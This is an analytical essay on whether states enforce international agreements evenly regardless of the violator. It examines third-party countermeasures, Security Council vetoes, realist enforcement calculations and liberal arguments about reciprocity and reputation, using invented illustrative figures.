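# Whether states enforce international agreements evenly, whoever the violator is

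## What even enforcement means and how it can be measured

There is no world government to punish states that break their agreements on borders, trade, weapons or war. Any penalty has to come from other states, and each decides for itself whether to act. Realist writers on international relations expect governments to punish rivals and excuse friends, while liberal writers see reasons, such as reputation, for a government to uphold a rule against anyone who breaks it.

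Suppose two states, one an ally of the United States and the other a rival, each seize a strip of a neighbour's land, and the United States sanctions only the rival. Real cases are seldom so clear. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore the aggression, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on an unprecedented scale. Yet, as Hofer (2025) points out in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, the governments that use sanctions most held back from sanctioning Israel over the war in Gaza. Malaysia, by contrast, reportedly does not recognise sanctions that states impose on their own authority, but it closed its ports to Israeli-flagged ships. Defenders of the Western position can reply that Israel was responding to an attack and Russia was not, so the two cases do not involve the same breach. Much of the dispute over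 double standards is about which violations are comparable.

A third state is one that is neither the violator nor the direct victim and must decide whether to respond. Enforcement means any material response that aims to end, reverse or deter a violation, from a cut in aid to the use of force. A third state enforces evenly if it responds in the same way to equally serious violations, whoever committed them. It enforces selectively if it punishes some violators but spares others for comparable conduct.

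Evenness in this sense does not depend on how much a government enforces, so a government that never punishes anyone is perfectly even. It must also be assessed for each government separately. If two hostile blocs each punished only the other's members, every violator would be punished, but every government in both blocs would be enforcing selectively.

### What the law allows third states to do

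The founders of the United Nations planned something like a police force. Article 43 of the UN Charter calls on members to place troops at the disposal of the Security Council. Kolb (2007), in *The Eternal Problem of Collective Security*, recounts that the members did not do so, and that when Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali revived the idea in 1992, the great powers quickly told him to keep quiet. States are therefore left with self-help, within the limits set by international law.

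The mildest form of self-help is to stop performing the treaty. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) permits this after a "material breach", meaning repudiation of the treaty or violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the other party may suspend or end it. If it has more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, so a single state friendly to the violator can block this. Without unanimity, a party specially affected by the breach may still suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and any party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, as when one member of a disarmament treaty rearms. Suspension is a poor penalty because it also releases the violator from obligations that the other parties wanted it to keep.

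The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) provide a wider basis for action. The Articles, a codification by a UN body of jurists, are not a binding treaty, but courts and tribunals often cite them. Some obligations are owed to the international community as a whole, and the standard example is the ban on aggression. Under Article 48, any state may demand that a violator of such an obligation stop and make reparation to the victim. Members of a treaty that protects a shared interest of the group have the same right towards one another.

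If the violator ignores the demand, what states may do next depends on whether their response would break an obligation to it. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no such obligation, such as ending voluntary aid or restricting diplomatic contacts, so it needs no legal excuse. A countermeasure does break an obligation to the target, for example by cancelling landing rights granted by an aviation treaty, and only the target's own earlier wrong excuses it. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force, should be reversible as far as possible, and must end once the violator complies. A state that takes a countermeasure after wrongly concluding that there was a violation may be responsible for a breach of its own.

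The direct victim of a breach clearly has the right to take countermeasures. The long dispute over Article 54 is about whether third states have that right too. A draft from 2000 included it. Many governments objected, and the Commission replaced the draft with a clause that leaves room for "lawful measures" by third states without settling which measures are lawful. It had found only a handful of precedents: the American trade ban on Uganda in 1978, Western suspension of Polish and Soviet landing rights in 1981, trade sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands crisis of 1982, and a few later cases. From these it concluded that there was "no clearly recognized entitlement" to act in the common interest.

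Many of the objections were about selective enforcement. Botswana warned that powerful states would use the right to take countermeasures against a weaker state that they "might particularly dislike for other reasons", and China warned that it would become a new pretext for power politics. Dawidowicz's *Third-party countermeasures* shows that states did not always act in line with their speeches. The United States and Britain opposed the draft although both had repeatedly taken such countermeasures. Tanzania called countermeasures a threat to small and weak states, but had itself used them against South Africa, Nigeria, Burundi and Zimbabwe.

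Dawidowicz concludes that third-party countermeasures are now part of international law. The European External Action Service's *Third Party Countermeasures under International Law* (2022) agrees and finds that the EU had a sound legal basis for closing its airspace to Russia, though it admits that mostly Western states apply the concept. Hofer disagrees, because custom becomes law only if states act believing that the law entitles them to, and governments nearly always describe their sanctions as foreign policy. The United States has even presented itself as an injured state in the Ukraine war, arguing that it paid for much of Ukraine's defence, so it does not have to claim a right as a third state. Hofer does see some movement since 2019, with Estonia, Poland, Ireland, Costa Rica, Italy and the Netherlands supporting such countermeasures and France opposing them. In December 2025 the EU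 decided to freeze the Russian central bank's assets indefinitely. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that the bank had challenged the freeze before the EU's General Court, which may therefore have to consider part of the question.

The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on whether enforcement is even. Many common penalties are retorsion, which any state may use against any other. The law of countermeasures also does not oblige third states to impose sanctions, so a government that punishes a rival and spares a friend for the same act breaks no rule.

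States can usually choose whether to enforce an agreement, but the Security Council can require them to. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, it may find that a threat to the peace or an act of aggression exists, order all members to cut economic and diplomatic ties, and authorise force. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. According to Kolb, the veto was created out of fear that trying to coerce a great power would break up the organisation and start a third world war. That reason concerns a state's strength, but during the Cold War the superpowers also used the veto to protect their ideological clients, so friendship with a superpower came to matter too.

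Both uses of the veto occurred in 2026. The United States vetoed a Russian draft on the Iran war, which American and Israeli strikes had triggered in February, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The draft would have failed anyway, since Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* records only four votes in favour, with Britain, France and seven others abstaining. In September Russia and China vetoed a US draft that would have extended the work of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran by a year. Eleven members had voted for it. Britain accused Russia and China of shielding Iran. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports their position that the sanctions had lapsed in October 2025, leaving the experts nothing to monitor. Britain replied that the sanctions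 still bound every member. If Britain is right, the veto ended the monitoring but left the sanctions in force, which protects a violator less visibly than vetoing the sanctions would.

### Whom a promise is directed against

Some states promise in advance to respond to a violation, and three kinds of promise are easy to confuse. In an alliance, states promise to help particular partners, usually against outsiders. In a guarantee, outside states promise to uphold a settlement or a country's status against any violator, who may be one of the guarantors. In a collective security system, all members promise to act against any member that commits aggression. Dinstein (2001), in *Collective security*, calls such a system "introverted" because it is directed at aggression by its own members, and calls a treaty of collective self-defence "extroverted".

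An alliance is partial by design, so a state that defends its ally against a rival but ignores a similar attack elsewhere has kept its word. Guarantees and collective security explicitly promise even treatment, so the same selectivity would break that promise. Kolb traces the weakness of collective security to this promise, because the theory treats states as interchangeable entities A, B and C, and in politics they are not.

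### The tools, and three reasons for leaving them unused

Enforcement usually starts in private, with a warning between officials or a threat to hold back an arms delivery. Public condemnation is easy and often accompanies stronger steps, but it counts as enforcement only if the speaker loses something by it. Stronger measures include cutting aid, withdrawing ambassadors, suspending the violator from an organisation (as the Arab League did to Syria in 2011), closing airspace, imposing trade embargoes and freezing state assets. Third parties can also arm the victim, as the EU did in 2022 when it agreed to reimburse up to €3.1 billion of military supplies to Ukraine. The most severe measures are blockade and armed attack, which the law allows only in self-defence, including the defence of another state at its request, or with Security Council authorisation.

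Because governments can respond to a violation in many ways, they can favour an ally by responding less severely. If a government puts an embargo on a rival but only delays one shipment to an ally, it has responded to both, so a record of only whether it responded will not show the difference in treatment.

A government may also do nothing, and friendship with the violator is only one possible reason. In the enforcement calculation, a third state weighs the benefits of punishing a violation against the harm it might suffer by doing so. Punishing a friend puts at risk a military base, a trading relationship or a reliable vote. A strong violator could retaliate, or there may be no available penalty that would change its behavior. If the violation threatens nobody much, punishing it brings so little benefit that even a small harm could outweigh it.

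A third state may spare a violator because the violator is a friend, because it is strong, or because the violation poses little threat. In principle these reasons can be told apart, since strength and low threat cannot explain sparing a weak friend after a grave violation, and friendship cannot explain sparing a strong rival. In practice they overlap. A small state backed by a great power is weak by itself, but anyone who punishes it has to reckon with its patron. Friendship also affects how dangerous an act looks, because an enforcer worries less about a missile in an ally's hands than about the same missile in a rival's. Whether two violations are "equally serious" therefore has to be judged by the rule broken and the harm done, not by the enforcer's fear. Otherwise almost any indulgence towards a friend would count as even enforcement by definition.

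### Why a simple punishment rate misleads

Comparing the share of rivals' violations that the enforcer punished with the share for allies can give a misleading picture of whether enforcement is even, as the invented figures below show.

| Violations | Number | Punished | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rivals, grave | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Rivals, minor | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Rivals, all | 100 | 30 | 30% |
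| Allies, grave | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Allies, minor | 30 | 2 | 6.7% |
| Allies, all | 40 | 6 | 15% |

Overall, the enforcer punishes 30% of rivals' violations and 15% of allies'. For grave violations, the rates are 45% for rivals and 40% for allies, and for minor ones they are nearly equal. Most of the overall gap arises because rivals commit mainly grave violations and allies mainly minor ones, which the enforcer seldom punishes, whoever commits them. If the allies had the same mix of grave and minor violations as the rivals, and the enforcer had punished each kind at the rate it actually applied to allies, their overall rate would have been about 27%. The remaining gap of about three percentage points depends on very few cases. One more penalty for a grave violation by an ally would raise the allies' rate for such violations from 40% to 50%, above the rivals' 45%.

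This correction depends on violations being accurately labelled "grave" or "minor". Suppose that ten of the allies' thirty minor violations were really grave, but the enforcer played them down because allies had committed them, and it punished none of the ten. The allies then have twenty grave violations with four penalties, a rate of 20% against the rivals' 45%, which again shows favouritism. A researcher who takes the classification from the enforcer's own statements, or from a body in which the enforcer has a veto, may therefore remove the bias under study from the data. Blocking inspectors has a similar effect, because undocumented violations are not counted.

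Private pressure distorts the figures in the other direction. The International Law Commission notes that extensive negotiations usually come before any countermeasure, and talks that succeed may leave no public trace. If the enforcer had quietly forced allies to reverse three of the six grave violations that appear unpunished in the table, its true rate of response to allies' grave violations would be 70%. Governments probably have more private leverage over allies, who depend on them for weapons and protection, than over rivals, from whom they may have little left to withhold. A count of public sanctions would then understate how strictly they treat allies. But the private pressure could equally have been a formality that the ally ignored, and outsiders cannot tell which without archives or testimony.

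Data on violations don't include those that the prospect of punishment deterred. An ally that expects to lose its patron's protection if it breaks a rule may decide not to break it, so the violations that do occur will mostly be ones the ally correctly expected the patron to let pass. A patron that deters its allies very effectively could therefore have the same low rate of punishment against them as an indulgent patron whose allies commit many more violations.

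## The realist case: states punish rivals and spare friends

Realists hold that governments act mainly to protect their own security and power, and that an ally is therefore usually right to expect its patron to let a violation pass. The political scientist Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, bases this view on five assumptions: there is no world government, all states have some means of attacking others, they can never be certain of one another's intentions, they want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He concludes that states fear each other and have to look after themselves, and that third states will punish an aggressor only if it serves their own interests. He is writing about aggression, the most serious kind of violation, but the reasoning should hold for lesser ones too, since third states usually have less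 at stake in them.

### What collective security asks of its members

Mearsheimer argues that collective security requires states to accept three norms that contradict realist reasoning. States must give up using force to change the status quo. They must treat an attack on any state as an attack on themselves and automatically join an overwhelming coalition against the aggressor. They must also trust each other to do both. He considers trust the most important, because a state that relies on the system and neglects its own defences and alliances is in serious danger if the other members back out.

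Woodrow Wilson, the American president who championed the League of Nations, wanted all nations to avoid alliances. If they had, no member would have had allies to favour. But states kept their alliances when they joined the League and, later, the United Nations.

Inis Claude, a scholar of international organisation whom Mearsheimer quotes at length, wrote that members must be able to rely on the system's "effectiveness and impartiality". A small state whose neighbour is a close friend of the strongest member can't count on that member's help if the neighbour attacks. It has good reason to find its own protector, which would then rather overlook the small state's violations. Favouritism by one powerful member can thus push the others back into alliances. Claude also pointed out that the theory assumes an aggressor acting alone or with one or two accomplices. If the violator has many friends,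 the remaining states may not be strong enough to deter it. Claude did not believe that governments would meet these conditions, and by 1992 he had held that opinion for about thirty years.

The realist Hans Morgenthau described the aim of collective security as creating "automatic obligations of a collective character". In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he argued that this could work only if states strong enough to overwhelm any aggressor agreed on the order they were defending and put its defence above their own quarrels. He thought they would rarely do either. That order is normally the existing one, which some states want to keep and others want to change. He also objected that requiring every state to join every war turns local conflicts into world conflicts.

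The demand that outsiders take sides against a wrongdoer was still fairly new when Morgenthau wrote. Thompson (1953), in *Collective Security Reexamined*, recalls that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries other states treated a war as a duel and tried to keep it from spreading. In 1932 US Secretary of State Henry Stimson announced that they would now have to name one or more combatants as lawbreakers. Some European politicians resisted the idea. Thompson quotes the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak, who said in the 1930s that there must be "a hierarchy in international obligations", because continental nations could not judge events thousands of kilometres away as they judged events that directly concerned them. Spaak's objection was about distance and interest, so a government that followed his advice would ignore a remote violation by a rival as readily as one by a friend.

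### Friends, old enemies and the other obstacles

Mearsheimer lists nine requirements for a collective security system, two of which depend on who the violator or the enforcer is. Some states are especially close for historical or ideological reasons, and he expects them to be reluctant to join a coalition against a friend. He finds it hard to imagine the United States using military force against Britain or Israel, even if the international community branded them aggressors. The prediction is plausible, but it covers only the most severe penalty. The United States put financial pressure on Britain during the Suez crisis of 1956. This is consistent with Mearsheimer's prediction, but it shows that a government unwilling to attack a friend may still be willing to hurt it.

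He also says that old enmities make collective action harder. His example is a European system, which would have to rely for enforcement on Germany and Russia, the two strongest states on the continent. He expects countries that remember the Second World War and the Soviet empire to resist this. His view extends naturally to the argument that a grudge also makes governments quicker to punish, though he does not make that argument himself.

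The remaining requirements would make it difficult to punish anyone:

- Outsiders must be able to tell the aggressor from the victim, and historians still argue about who started the First World War.
- All aggression must be wrong, yet Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1979 removed the murderous government of Pol Pot.
- Members must share the burden fairly, although each has an incentive to leave the fighting to others.
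- Help must come quickly, but the United States took more than six months to assemble the coalition that freed Kuwait.
- States must be willing to widen a local war, to give up their freedom to decide whether to fight, and to use force in the name of a theory that condemns it.

If these were the only problems, enforcement would be weak but even. Some of them also make favouritism easier. When the facts are unclear, for example, a government can accept its friend's account of who attacked first without admitting that it is sparing a violator. But most of Mearsheimer's argument is about why collective security fails, and much less is about whom it fails to punish. He cites the record of the League of Nations, which he says failed all six of its serious tests in the 1930s, but that record alone doesn't show whether states held back out of favouritism, fear, indifference or reluctance to bear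 the burden of enforcement.

### Why the same violation looks worse when a rival commits it

More generally, realists expect uneven treatment because they think states care about relative gains. Such states consider not just how much they get from an agreement (their absolute gains) but also how much others get, because a rival that gains more may later turn its advantage into military power. Mearsheimer argues that states must think mainly in relative terms, since their safety depends on how strong they are compared with others. Cheating is most dangerous in military agreements, where it can shift the balance of power quickly enough for the cheater to win a war.

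Suppose an arms agreement allows a government and its rival 500 missiles each, and the government's ally 100. Together, the government and its ally have 600, which is 100 more than the rival. That lead disappears if the rival secretly builds another 100, but doubles to 200 if the ally builds them instead. Either violation breaks the same rule by the same amount, but only the rival's makes the government less safe.

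This conclusion holds only if the alliance lasts and the ally would use its missiles for a common purpose. The rival may also respond to the ally's violation by building 100 missiles of its own, which would return the lead to 100 and leave the government with no gain and no limit on its rival. Even a government that cares only about relative gains may therefore want to stop an ally from cheating if it expects the rival to find out and do the same.

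Mearsheimer's evidence on relations between allies is also mixed. He notes that the United States benefited strategically during the Cold War when allied industrial democracies grew stronger. But he cites three studies which found that relative gains mattered even within this group. Stephen Krasner found that states cooperating on international communications worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. Joseph Grieco reached a similar result for American and European efforts to carry out agreements on non-tariff trade barriers. Michael Mastanduno found that the same concern shaped American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

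These studies are about bargaining and policy rather than punishing violations, so they bear on the question only indirectly. They do suggest that an ally can expect more leniency if it gains at the expense of a rival or an outsider than if it gains at the expense of the enforcer's own industries. Mearsheimer discusses the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that relative gains matter little when war is so costly that nobody expects the use of force. If Powell is right, a government that does not fear war with its rival has less reason to treat the rival's violations more harshly than an ally's.

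### The enforcement calculation

Realists do not usually write their argument as a formula, but a simple one makes it easier to see what the prediction depends on. A government punishes a violation if

pB + R > C

Here p is how much the government's own punishment raises the chance that the violator will comply again. B is the benefit to the government if the violator does comply. R is the value of being known as a state that enforces agreements. C is the harm to the government from punishing, including lost trade, retaliation and a damaged relationship with the violator. B, R and C must be in the same units, and all the values below are invented.

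| Violator | p | B | R | C | pB + R − C | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Rival | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | +1.5 | Punish |
| Ally | 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | −1.3 | Spare |
| Rival able to retaliate | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | −1.5 | Spare |
| Neutral state, minor violation | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.1 | Spare |
| Rival whom others already punish | 0.02 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.3 | Spare |

The first comparison is between the rival and the ally, assuming both have broken the same rule and done the same harm. Punishing the rival has only a 20% chance of success, but the rival's violation threatens the government, so B is high. The government and the rival have little trade or goodwill to lose, so C is low. The government has more leverage over the ally, so punishment is three times as likely to work. But the government would gain little from the ally's compliance and would put a valuable relationship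 at risk.

The government therefore punishes the state it is less able to influence. It would punish the rival at any chance of success above 5%. It would not punish the ally even if success were certain, because it would gain a total of 2.5 and lose 3.

The ally escapes punishment only because B is low and C is also high. If its violation threatened the government as much as the rival's (a B of 10), the net value of punishing it would be +3.5. If punishing it cost no more than punishing the rival (a C of 1), the net value would be +0.7. The realist prediction is therefore most reliable when the ally is valuable to the enforcer and its violation harms someone else. It is much weaker when the enforcer could easily replace the ally or the violation threatens the enforcer directly.

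Reputation could also change the decision about the ally, but R would have to exceed 1.8, more than three times the 0.5 in the table. Liberal institutionalists would say that 0.5 is too low because they place great value on a state's reputation and its prospects of future cooperation. Realists tend to give R a small value because they expect other governments to judge a state by its present interests and power rather than by its past actions.

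In the third and fourth rows, strength and low threat protect the violator. In the last row, other governments are already punishing the rival, so one more set of sanctions adds only two percentage points to the chance of success. Mearsheimer calls this buck-passing. He notes that during the First World War, Britain, France and Russia each tried to get the others to bear the losses of defeating Germany, although all three were at war with it. Realists should therefore expect a government to hold back when a rival threatens mainly someone else, or when others will punish it. A third state may even welcome a war between two others because it weakens both, or join the aggressor for a share of the spoils.

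The formula compares one penalty with doing nothing, but the government could also quietly delay an arms delivery to the ally. If the delay has a 30% chance of success and the government loses only 0.5 by it, it is worth doing even if nobody else learns of it and R is zero, because the expected gain is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. A careful realist would therefore argue that states often don't punish allies for acts they punish rivals for, and that when they do, they choose penalties that are quieter and less damaging to themselves.

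### When realists expect states to turn on their friends

In balance-of-power reasoning, no friendship is permanent. Mearsheimer describes alliances as temporary marriages of convenience, in which today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. A state joins with others against whoever is becoming too strong, even a friend. Thompson quotes Theodore Roosevelt, who said that if Britain failed to keep the balance of power in Europe, the United States would have to restore it, "never mind against which country" it had to act. Roosevelt's policy is in a sense impartial, but it would respond to a state's strength, whether or not that state had broken any agreements. A weak state could break any number of them without upsetting the balance.

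Mearsheimer's example is German reunification. Britain and France had been allies of West Germany for almost forty-five years, yet both began to think about the dangers of a united Germany as soon as the Cold War ended. This shows that fear can revive between close allies, but not that they punish each other, because Germany had broken no agreement and Britain and France eventually accepted reunification.

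Realists also disagree about how much power states want. Mearsheimer thinks states try to gain as much power over others as they can. The realists he calls defensive, including Kenneth Waltz and Joseph Grieco, think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance of power. A defensive realist would expect a government to tolerate an ally's violation if it doesn't affect that balance, but to worry if it provokes the other side. On Mearsheimer's view, the government has more reason to welcome any violation that strengthens its own side.

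The argument about Britain and Israel fits awkwardly with the rest of Mearsheimer's theory. If alliances are marriages of convenience, historical and ideological ties should not protect a violator for long. He could reply that the United States spares these two states because they are useful to it, but then its tolerance should shrink when they become less useful, for instance after a common enemy disappears. If the tolerance lasts, the favouritism must come from sentiment, domestic politics or shared values rather than from the motives realism describes.

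Present alignments raise a similar difficulty. Mearsheimer's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) examines great-power competition over the past 226 years. According to a summary in the magazine India's World, he regards the alignment of China and Russia against the United States as an important anomaly, because Russia and the United States should both want to balance against a rising China. He blames NATO's expansion, which he argues antagonised Russia. Anyone who predicted from the balance of power alone which violators Russia would spare would have wrongly left out China. Starting from actual alignments gives better predictions, but then the theory no longer explains who a state's friends are.

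Friendship probably predicts how a great power treats its weaker partners better than it predicts how great powers treat each other. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face a security dilemma, in which the steps one takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and that this almost always leads them to compete. A small ally that breaks an agreement seldom threatens its patron in this way.

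### What would count against the realist account

The formula can fit any decision if a researcher chooses the values after seeing the decision. If a government punishes an ally, the researcher can say that B was higher than it looked, and if it spares a rival, the researcher can say the same of C. To test realism, the researcher has to estimate both values before looking at the decision, using factors such as trade, military bases, dependence on arms and the threat that the violation poses.

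The strongest evidence against the realist case would be a government that punished a valuable ally for a violation that did not threaten it, and lost something as important as a military base as a result. An angry statement from the ally would not be a serious enough loss. If the ally's conduct had endangered the punishing government's own plans, the case would be much weaker evidence, since realists expect states to defend their interests against friends too. Cutting aid to an ally after the alliance had already broken down would not count against the realist case.

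A single case of this kind could be a miscalculation, which Mearsheimer allows for because states act on imperfect information, but a pattern would be harder to dismiss. If governments punished weak allies and weak rivals about as often and as severely for equally grave violations, friendship would have little of the effect that realists claim. Repeated failures to punish a weak rival would also count against realists if punishment required little sacrifice and no other state was likely to act. Harsh sanctions on a hostile state do little to settle the question, because a government committed to enforcing the rule against everyone would impose them as well.

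## The liberal case: reciprocity, reputation and institutions

Some liberals have believed that all states will unite against any aggressor, and realists often attribute this view to liberals in general. Other liberals make more modest claims, and one line of liberal thought implies that states will be lenient with their friends.

### Three liberal claims

The Wilsonian claim, named after Woodrow Wilson, is that all states will act against any aggressor. It predicts perfectly even enforcement, and few scholars defend it now. In *'Collective Security' Is on Life Support* (2025), the realist Stephen Walt writes that collective security cannot be dead because it "was never alive". In *Diplomacy*, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger argues that it has never defeated an act of aggression involving a major power. Governments either refused to call the act aggression or disagreed about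 sanctions, and they agreed only on the weakest sanctions that any member wanted.

Institutionalists claim that self-interested states can benefit from enforcing an agreement if they deal with each other repeatedly and know who is complying. Keohane and Martin (1995) defend this claim in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to Mearsheimer. They agree with him that states are egoists and that no higher authority enforces agreements. They expect cooperation only where states share significant interests, and they explicitly decline to defend Wilson's version. Much of Mearsheimer's attack on collective security, including his list of nine requirements, therefore doesn't apply to their position.

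Keohane and Martin also point out that in 1990 Mearsheimer expected NATO to decline without a Soviet threat and the European Community to weaken, but by 1995 both were expanding. They ask why governments would put money and prestige into organisations that make no difference. This is a fair challenge, but it shows only that governments find these organisations useful, not necessarily for punishing violators.

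The third claim is that shared democracy or trade keeps states at peace. Mearsheimer mentions one version, that prosperous democracies do not fight one another. If democracies trust each other's intentions, they will be less alarmed when one of them violates an agreement than when a dictatorship does the same. If they also trade heavily, sanctions will hurt the government that imposes them. Both are reasons for leniency, so a liberal who relies on them should expect democracies to punish each other less often than they punish outsiders. Realists expect the same leniency between allies, but for different reasons.

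The prediction is weaker for trade disputes than for war. A government in a trade dispute can withhold trade as well as lose it, and exporters harmed by a friendly state's tariffs will demand a response. The political scientist Miles Kahler calls domestic groups with a stake in an agreement "compliance constituencies", and notes that they press their governments both to comply and to sanction foreign violators.

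### Concerts as a weaker form of collective security

Charles and Clifford Kupchan argue in *The Promise of Collective Security* (1995) that states resist an aggressor better under agreed rules than when each fends for itself. They look for a workable scheme between Wilson's plan and pure self-help. The one they think most practical is a concert, a small group of great powers that consult regularly and decide together how to respond, without a binding promise to fight. If some members refuse to act, the states under direct threat can still form the alliance they would have formed anyway, and any other members that join will make it stronger.

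The argument that collective security carries almost no risk assumes that states keep up their defences while they wait to see who will help. Rendall (2002), in *Concerts and Collective Security*, reports critics' warning that such a system could make states complacent and lead them to respond to an aggressor too late.

The historical model is the Concert of Europe, which the great powers set up in 1815. According to The National Interest's *Collective Security Is America's Only Hope*, these powers had joined forces to defeat Napoleonic France, and afterwards kept competing but worked together to stop any member from breaking the concert's rules. The model became popular again when the Cold War ended, and Lindley counts more than a dozen proposals for something similar.

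A concert depends on the consent of its strongest members, so it can hardly act against one of them. *The False Premise of Realism* (Ruggie 1995) describes Franklin Roosevelt's design for the United Nations in these terms, as a collective security organisation that the permanent members of the Security Council could use but that nobody could use against them.

A concert of great powers could also protect their friends. Aspenia Online's *The elusive Concert of Powers* considers a more recent proposal by Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan and doubts that great powers would stop using force unilaterally, for example China over Taiwan. It suggests that a concert that let each power intervene in its own sphere of influence would be more realistic, though world opinion would not accept it. Such a concert would build in favouritism, because each great power would judge its own clients.

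### Who will pay for punishment

States may fail to punish a violation even when they all want it to stop. In 1985 Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane called this the sanctioning problem. States have to identify the violator, punish it without hurting those that complied, and have enough reason to act. The last condition is difficult because punishing a violator also hurts the state that does it, while every state shares the benefit.

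Suppose ten states would each gain 1 if a violator stopped, but one of them would have to give up 4 to punish it. Punishment would leave the group 6 better off but the punishing state 3 worse off, so each state waits for another to act. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, adds that the incentive to punish falls as membership grows. But more members may help if each one makes the agreement more valuable, a possibility Norman and Trachtman include in their model of customary international law.

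Free-riding doesn't protect every violator equally. Suppose one of the ten states is a rival of the violator and would gain 5 from stopping it. That state will punish the violator even if no other state helps. A violator with no such rival will escape punishment, even if all ten states disapprove. Enforcement may therefore be uneven even if no state sets out to spare a friend, because only states with a private reason to punish are willing to do so.

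### Reciprocity

The simplest institutionalist solution is reciprocity. In tit for tat, a state begins by cooperating and then does whatever the other side did last. Downs explains that the threatened punishment must outweigh what the violator would gain. A state that could save $20 million by ignoring a pollution treaty needs a stronger deterrent than one that could save $2 million. The punishment can also take a different form from the violation. Instead of polluting in return, the other members can impose a fine, withdraw diplomats or halt talks on another subject.

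Some agreements need no threat of enforcement. States that have agreed on procedures for bank transfers or emergencies at sea gain nothing by departing from them. Enforcement matters when each state would do better by cheating while the others comply, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

A government that strictly followed tit for tat would treat friends and rivals alike, since its response would depend only on what the other side did. But it also has to decide whether a violation took place. Downs warns that a false alarm can set off a spiral of retaliation, so states should demand more evidence before they punish when their information is poor. A government can still favour its allies when it weighs that evidence. It may accept a blurred photograph as proof against a rival but ask for an inspector's report on an ally. Institutions can narrow this difference by giving all members the same evidence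 and a common procedure for judging it.

### Why sparing one violator can be expensive

Tit for tat mainly concerns a violator and its victim. Institutionalists also have to explain why a third state would punish the violator at some loss to itself. They answer that the state could lose the whole agreement if it is lenient.

Suppose an agreement is worth 1 a year to a government that values each year at 0.9 of the year before (a discount factor of 0.9). From next year on, the agreement is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. If the government spares a violator, other members may cheat too, and the chance that the agreement collapses for good rises by 20 percentage points. Sparing the violator therefore lowers the agreement's expected value to the government by 0.2 × 9, or 1.8. The government will punish the violator if it would lose 1 by doing so, but not if it would lose 3.

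The table shows variations on this invented example. In each row, the agreement is worth 1 a year, and the government assumes punishment would prevent the rise in the chance of collapse.

| Violator and situation | Discount factor | Rise in chance of collapse | Cost of leniency | Cost of punishing | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Rival | 0.9 | 20 points | 1.8 | 1 | Punish |
| Valuable ally | 0.9 | 20 points | 1.8 | 3 | Spare |
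| Rival, short-sighted government | 0.8 | 20 points | 0.8 | 1 | Spare |
| Rival, others likely to punish | 0.9 | 5 points | 0.45 | 1 | Spare |
| Valuable ally, obvious favouritism | 0.9 | 35 points | 3.15 | 3 | Punish |

The first two rows show that a government can value the agreement, think about the future and still enforce selectively. The two rows differ only in how much the government loses by punishing the violator, and it loses more by punishing the ally.

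In the last row, the government punishes the ally because sparing it would do unusual damage. Members that see a powerful state excuse its friend may conclude that the rules apply only to outsiders, and start to leave. With these figures, the chance of collapse has to rise by more than a third before punishing the ally is the better choice. A liberal might find this plausible for an agreement that depends on a few distrustful states. A realist would answer that agreements usually survive an unpunished violation or two. The example doesn't show which of them is right.

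### Reputation

The sanctioning problem would be smaller if violators suffered without other states having to sacrifice anything to punish them. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues in *How International Law Works* (2008) that damage to their reputation makes violators suffer in this way. A state known for breaking promises will find fewer partners and get worse terms from them. A government that asks such a state for extra safeguards is protecting itself, so it has reason to ask even if that state is a friend.

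Friends and rivals may draw different conclusions from the same violation. Blandford's *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* reviews several doubts about Guzman's argument. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner point out that states have different reputations in different fields. Rachel Brewster adds that the reasons for breaking one kind of agreement may be irrelevant to another, and that a new government can repair the damage to a state's reputation. By the same reasoning, an ally that cheats a common enemy has not shown that it would cheat its friends.

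Guzman himself puts limits on the theory. Thompson's *The rational enforcement of international law* (2009) summarises him as saying that reputation has little effect when important security interests are at stake, when a state already has a bad name, or when the facts or rules are unclear. Guzman describes its influence as "a thumb on the scale". In an earlier article, he thought international law was unlikely to affect arms agreements, territorial limits or the laws of war.

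Blandford (2011) thinks this underestimates what violators of security treaties have to lose. Other states may see the violation as a sign that the violator recognises no limits, and respond by forming alliances against it, arming themselves, or refusing informal help such as military bases and votes at the United Nations. A public commitment gives them a clear standard for judging its behaviour, which makes it easier to react together. One of his examples is the early Cold War, when Soviet violations of wartime agreements helped unite a new alliance around the United States.

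These consequences can be severe even if no state is trying to uphold the rule. But they depend on how threatened other states feel, so they are milder when the violator is a friend. Blandford's argument gives a state good reason not to violate a security treaty, but it gives the violator's allies little reason to punish it.

Reputation affects the enforcer too. Thompson argues that a state that punishes a violator can become known both as a defender of the law and as tough, two reputations that usually conflict. This works well when the violator is a rival. A state that punishes an ally may gain both reputations but lose its reputation as a loyal protector, which its other allies may care about more.

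### The sanctioners' dilemma

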